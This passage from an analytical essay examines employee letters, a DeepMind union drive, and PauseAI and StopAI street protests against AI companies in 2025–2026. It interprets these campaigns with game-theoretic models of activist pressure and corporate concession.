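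The first principle came up again at DeepMind in October 2026, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Liguori also made public her employment contract, which barred her for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is looking to amend such clauses retroactively. One person's disclosure and some bad publicity were enough, as at OpenAI, to move the company on a demand that was specific and easy to meet, but Liguori's objection to the military contracts had no such effect.

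### Letters against military contracts in 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March the total was close to 900.

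OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, then tightened its surveillance clause after the backlash. Google did not sign until late April. Just before it did, about 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their argument that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with harmful uses. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

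Google's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful purpose". It states that the Pentagon should not use them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Google's employees signed in larger numbers than OpenAI's but obtained less. Publicity may be part of the reason. OpenAI faced a consumer boycott, whereas Google said so little internally about its deal that some employees had not heard of the letter. If so, the boycott influenced OpenAI more than the wording of its amendment suggests. But the circumstances had also changed by April, because several competitors had accepted similar terms and Google had seen how the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

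Turner had meanwhile tried to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body that Dean would lead. Dean signed the court brief for Anthropic but did not take up the proposal. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received an assessment. The final contract had no binding limits, as Turner would expect if Dean had never threatened to leave.

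Dean did leave that summer to found a start-up. A note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a report that Pichai tried in several meetings to keep Dean and his co-founders. This supports Turner's view that a few departures could hurt Google badly. But no public evidence connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon, and a departure nobody threatened in advance gives a company no reason to concede. Turner was also a disappointed participant, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of other people.

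The employees may have affected the Pentagon more than Google's management. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the court brief made them worry it might back out again. The two-player model leaves out customers' doubts about a company whose employees have won before. Those doubts give managers a reason to refuse the next demand conspicuously, which fits the fifth prediction, that companies cultivate a reputation for toughness.

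In July about 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed another letter (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). This was public politics, because the signatories asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the letter (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026). Senior staff may find such a letter easier to sign, since it does not ask their own employer to give up business that a competitor would take.

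### A union at DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98 per cent of voters backed the bid, but only members of the Communication Workers Union took part. The employees want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its 2018 weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds. Their plans include "research strikes", in which they would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

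Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Employees came away from the talks feeling that management was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, and Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

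With that application the employees began to rely on public order, so the campaign is no longer purely private politics. Google argues that a union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday but not over which contracts the company accepts, and the British statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holiday by default. Winning a ballot would therefore not by itself oblige Google to discuss Pentagon contracts. But it would give the employees an organisation that could outlast a single letter, which they lacked when Google dropped its weapons pledge.

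### Maven and Nimbus among 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues include Maven and Nimbus in a wider set of 43 disputes over AI, from exam grading in Britain to facial recognition in São Paulo. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and adding cases from two earlier academic studies and from the news. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new patterns.

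The researchers found six kinds of response from the institutions:

- denying responsibility, for instance by blaming a customer or the AI system itself;
- denying the harm or playing it down;
- restricting who can challenge them, and where;
- defending the system as the right choice;
- avoiding scrutiny through trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements;
- making small or delayed concessions.

They place the Nimbus clause in the third group. The last describes OpenAI's contract amendment quite well, although it has no counterpart in Baron and Diermeier's basic model.

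Five factors shaped the outcomes. Challengers did better when they could trace a tangible harm to someone, when they had allies and publicity, and when the institution had little to lose by changing course. Enforceable rules and the way challengers framed the problem also helped. Pi and colleagues stress that strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another, and they find that what an institution stands to lose by changing course and what alternatives it has can matter at least as much as a campaign's publicity. That agrees with the model's central condition, although they build on a theory of accountability rather than on Baron's.

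The study cannot show how often campaigns succeed, because it relies on public sources, which cover prominent conflicts more and seldom record what a company changes internally. Turner mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and a decision like that can easily stay secret. The recorded outcome also depends on when researchers close a case. Pi and colleagues list Maven as resolved in the year it began, with a lasting change of policy among its results, although Google had dropped the weapons pledge more than a year before their study appeared.

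## Street protests, hunger strikes and blockades by PauseAI, StopAI and others

Most people who protest outside AI companies' offices have no subscription to cancel and no job there to quit, but they can embarrass a company, block its doors or ask politicians to restrain it. They tend to ask for far more than a better contract clause, because many of them want the companies to stop developing more powerful AI.

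### Two groups that split over breaking the law

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local groups that call for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and it mostly holds small, lawful protests. StopAI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders had refused to let them take illegal direct action. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other StopAI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

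StopAI protests at companies but directs its demands partly at the state. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* quotes a call, apparently from StopAI, for the US government to shut down OpenAI and every other company building AGI.

The two groups moved further apart in November 2025, when OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from someone linked to StopAI. StopAI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who tried to stop him buying weapons. It denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI began, although Transformer notes that PauseAI had organised a protest with the man the year before.

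### A narrow demand on Google DeepMind

In 2025 PauseAI campaigned over a promise Google had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other developers had agreed there to test their most advanced models for severe risks and to be open about how they did it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It called the release experimental and published a report some weeks later.

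About 60 people protested outside DeepMind's London office on 30 June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that PauseAI had organised. The signatories asked Google to define when it considers a model deployed, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test its models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the protest, so the protest cannot have caused its release. The demands would have been much easier for Google to meet than a pause, and the first prediction is that companies meet specific demands that are easy to satisfy. But companies need some pressure to meet even easy demands, and a street protest by 60 people posed little threat to Google. Agreeing could also have looked like an admission that Google had broken its word.

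### From hunger strikes to a blockade

Other protests made much larger demands. The table lists the main ones; a dash marks actions with no known arrests.

| Date | Action | Main demand | Turnout | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind | Stop developing frontier AI | 3 | – |
| March 2026 | March from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Public commitments to pause | Nearly 200 | – |
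| 11 July 2026 | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and DeepMind | End the AI race | Hundreds | – |
| 10 August 2026 | Occupation at OpenAI's Washington office | Politicians to "Dump Big Tech" | Over 30 | 13 |
| 20 October 2026 | Rally at OpenAI, San Francisco | A freeze and federal rules | About 24 | – |
| 19 November 2026 | Blockade of Anthropic | Ban self-improving AI | Over 100 | 4 |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike at Anthropic | Any one of eight conditions | 1, briefly 2 | – |

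Reichstadter began the first hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet followed with hunger strikes outside DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after he fainted. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days. The strikes attracted press coverage, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

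Trazzi then helped to organise the march of March 2026, which, according to Futurism, he called the biggest AI safety protest in US history so far. The July march was larger. Hunter's photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) show marchers with a "Stop the AI Race" banner and a giant "Pause AI" sign. No company is known to have changed a policy because of either march.

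The August occupation at OpenAI's lobbying office made a demand that elected politicians, rather than OpenAI, could grant, and it had little to do with OpenAI's conduct towards its customers or its models. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes students holding the building's lobby for two hours with signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the occupation with QuitGPT, as one of many actions in more than 20 states that called on politicians to break with the technology industry.

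The November blockade was on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, was among the protesters. Dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway from about noon until police made arrests at about 2.30 pm, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).

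Activists usually embarrass a company by publicising something it would rather hide. The protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut picked what looked like a good moment to harm the company, since investors were watching, but they had little to reveal. As Pho (2026) points out in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Anthropic's own paperwork had already warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

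Elliot Callender, aged 22, started his hunger strike four days later. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could satisfy him by halting all its AI research and spending at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, or by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product. The remaining conditions include government action against recursive self-improvement and his health declining past limits he had set.

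The warning is the cheapest of these demands, and Callender's promise to stop partly solves the hold-up problem. He said he would take the same demand to OpenAI next, which would also move the pressure to a competitor. But his promise does not bind StopAI or anyone else. A label on every product would also probably cost Anthropic more than a paragraph in a prospectus, because customers would see it each time they opened Claude but not on rival chatbots.

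In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), Callender describes the threat as a fast of more than 40 days, which would be "bad press for Anthropic". *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Because Callender had announced health limits, Anthropic could expect the strike to end without a concession.

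### What a pause would cost

In 2023, Tyler Johnston, who had worked on corporate campaigns at the animal welfare charity The Humane League, explained why a pause is so hard to win. He was replying to researcher Jamie Harris's proposal that AI safety groups learn from campaigns against food companies. In Johnston's experience, a company gives in when it expects resisting the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. This is Baron and Diermeier's condition without the reward, although Johnston did not mention them.

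A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays perhaps 10 or 20 per cent more for one ingredient, a cost that is low and, more importantly, limited. An AI company that slows down may lose its place in a race for an extremely valuable technology, and Johnston doubted that this loss has any limit. His example was Google, which had more than 90 per cent of the search market and still treated Microsoft's launch of an AI chatbot in Bing as an emergency.

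Harris replied that the race also makes the companies more vulnerable. If falling behind does a company so much harm, then anything that could delay it by a few months is a powerful threat. Johnston accepted the point and became much less sure of his original conclusion.

A small extension of the model, which neither of them proposed, shows when each is right. Suppose that every month of delay costs a company V. A pause of m months while rivals continue then costs Vm. If activists can delay the company's work by d months, they inflict a harm of Vd, and a responsive company accepts the pause if

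Vm ≤ Vd + r

With no reward, V cancels out and the condition becomes m ≤ d. However valuable the race is, activists who want a six-month pause must be able to threaten a delay of at least six months. Key researchers might cause a delay that long by resigning together, but a two-and-a-half-hour blockade of the front doors does not. If protesters can inflict only bad publicity, which does not grow with V, a more valuable race makes a pause harder to obtain, as Johnston first argued.

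Johnston also raised the difficulty that companies readily make vague commitments but avoid precise ones that others could hold them to. Animal welfare groups could point to an existing certification standard, but in 2023 AI campaigners had no agreed set of tests to demand. In the DeepMind campaign, PauseAI tried to make a loose promise precise after the fact by asking Google to define "deployed".

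Some activists try to reduce the cost of conceding by asking for a conditional pause, which binds a company only if its rivals join. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. A company that halts together with its rivals does not fall behind them, and it loses nothing until they agree. If DeepMind expects a joint halt to cost it 100 and puts the chance of universal agreement at 5 per cent, the promise has an expected cost of 5.

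The promise would be easy for a company to make, but it would probably never take effect, so it is worth little to the activists by itself. It helps them mainly by making it easier for the next company to promise the same. Each company can also point to one that has not agreed. Still, DeepMind did not respond to a specific request that was easy to meet. This counts against the first prediction, but only mildly, because three people fasting in two cities could do the companies little harm.

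### Whether a radical group helps a moderate one

Protests that win nothing themselves could still help other groups through the radical flank effect, which Baron and colleagues divide into two forms. A confrontational group may allow a moderate one to get more from a company, and may also make the moderate group look more appealing.

Their game has two activists and two companies that track internet users for advertisers. One company is a self-regulator with a basic privacy policy, and the other only maximises profit. Each company first offers the cooperative activist a privacy policy and states how much revenue it will sacrifice for that policy. The cooperative activist then chooses one company as a partner and gives it an endorsement worth $20. The confrontational activist attacks the other company, which then has to improve its privacy protection by as much as the campaign would harm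 it.

A company that wins the partnership with an offer x ends up with 20 − x, and one that loses ends up with −h, where h is the threatened harm. Each company is therefore willing to offer up to 20 + h. The best offer is $50 when the threatened harm is $30, and $72 when it is $52. The cooperative activist threatens nobody but gains from every increase in the threat, so it has a reason to help pay for the confrontational campaign.

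The researchers had people play these roles separately online, obtained 837 usable responses and combined them by computer into complete games. Offers rose with the threatened harm but were $8 to $14 below the predicted levels. Of the 161 people who played the cooperative activist and chose how much to give, about half contributed $10 to the confrontational campaign and another 17 per cent contributed $20. Sixty-nine per cent chose the self-regulator as their partner.

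When players in the confrontational role could set a separate budget for each company, they also spent less against the self-regulator, about $12 on average compared with $20 to $21 against the profit-maximiser. Baron and colleagues say that the experiment measures this favouritism and does not test their theory. The players were online workers who earned between $1 and $1.50 for about ten minutes, so the results are weak evidence about committed activists.

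The mechanism also requires a moderate group that will settle for a partial improvement and can offer a company some protection in return. PauseAI's methods are moderate, but its main demand is not. Harris noted in 2023 that research institutes advised companies while protest groups wanted a moratorium, but hardly any organisations kept up pressure for something in between. PauseAI's DeepMind campaign came closer to filling the moderate role than its marches did.

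Evidence on how the public reacts is mixed. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to its cause. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a faction's radical tactics raised support for a moderate faction of the same movement, but a radical agenda alone did not.

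StopAI's blockades could therefore reduce support for StopAI while making PauseAI look reasonable, if the public can tell the two groups apart. However, none of these experiments concerned AI, and people may judge a sit-in less harshly than property damage.

### Why protesters choose Anthropic

The favouritism in the experiment seems to conflict with Baron and Diermeier's model, which predicts that activists hold a company to a higher standard if its practices are already better. Anthropic is a useful case because many activists consider it more careful than its competitors, and it had just refused the Pentagon's terms.

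Protesters have put pressure on Anthropic, but they have not held it to a higher standard than its rivals. Both San Francisco hunger strikes and the November blockade took place at Anthropic's headquarters. Members of QuitGPT joined the March protest there within weeks of a boycott from which Anthropic had gained customers. The marchers made similar demands of OpenAI and xAI, and Callender planned to demand the same warning from OpenAI.

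The choice of target is easier to explain by how likely the company is to respond. A contributor to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* on the forum LessWrong argued that a hunger striker at the entrance would start more debate at Anthropic because many of its employees care about safety, while conceding that it might seem more natural to protest at the most reckless company. In the model's terms, Anthropic was more likely to be a responsive target, which justifies both a larger threat and a larger demand. A critic in a discussion of the same title on another forum thought the strike had no chance of coercing Anthropic and would reach only people who already agreed.

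These protesters may also not see Anthropic as the better company on the issue they care about. In November it disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. One protester blocking the door told The San Francisco Focal that Anthropic was the company closest to recursive self-improvement. Someone who believes this has no reason to go easier on Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons.

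### When a government may step in

Many of these protests address politicians as well as companies. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) shows how the prospect of regulation changes the purpose of a boycott. In its model, an activist, a company and a regulator can each act at any time. Without the regulator, a boycott is a war of attrition in which both sides lose money and each hopes the other will give up first. The activist continues because the company may self-regulate to end the boycott.

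With a regulator present, the company self-regulates to avoid a law, which would cost it more than a change it designs itself. The regulator would also rather wait for the company than bear the cost of legislating. Let v be the yearly benefit that the regulator sees in the change, w the yearly cost of imposing it, and δ the discount rate, which measures impatience. If the company self-regulates at a rate s, the regulator is indifferent between acting and waiting when

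v − w = vs/(s + δ), which gives s = δ(v − w)/w

With v = 4, w = 1 and δ = 0.05, s is 0.15, which gives about a 14 per cent chance of self-regulation in any year. If imposing the rule becomes half as burdensome, s rises to 0.35 and the chance to about 30 per cent. A government that can legislate more easily will wait only if the company is likely to self-regulate sooner, so it is less likely to need to legislate.

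This formula does not include boycotts. In the equilibrium Egorov and Harstad focus on, the company self-regulates at the same rate during a boycott as after one, but the regulator acts at a higher rate during it. Activists accept the burden of a boycott because it makes a law more likely. One of their examples is Nestlé, which made small concessions on its marketing of infant formula during repeated boycotts and then reversed them. India effectively banned its promotions in 2003.

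This helps explain the rally of 20 October 2026, when about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office, too few to do the company any measurable harm. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), they were part of a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses that demanded a freeze so that the public and Congress could set rules. The organiser, a non-profit called Irreplaceable, had started in August to bring about federal legislation. Such a campaign is better judged by whether Congress acts than by whether OpenAI responds.

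On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Egorov and Harstad's model suggests one possible motive, since limits that the companies write themselves would probably cost them less than limits written by Congress. Altman and Brockman may also mean what they said, that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

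OpenAI's proposal came eleven days after the blockade at Anthropic and six weeks after the October rally, but no public evidence links it to either. It is not yet self-regulation, because OpenAI has proposed an agreement but has not changed its practice. Like Trazzi's conditional pause, it depends on rivals joining, and they would have to agree on a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.
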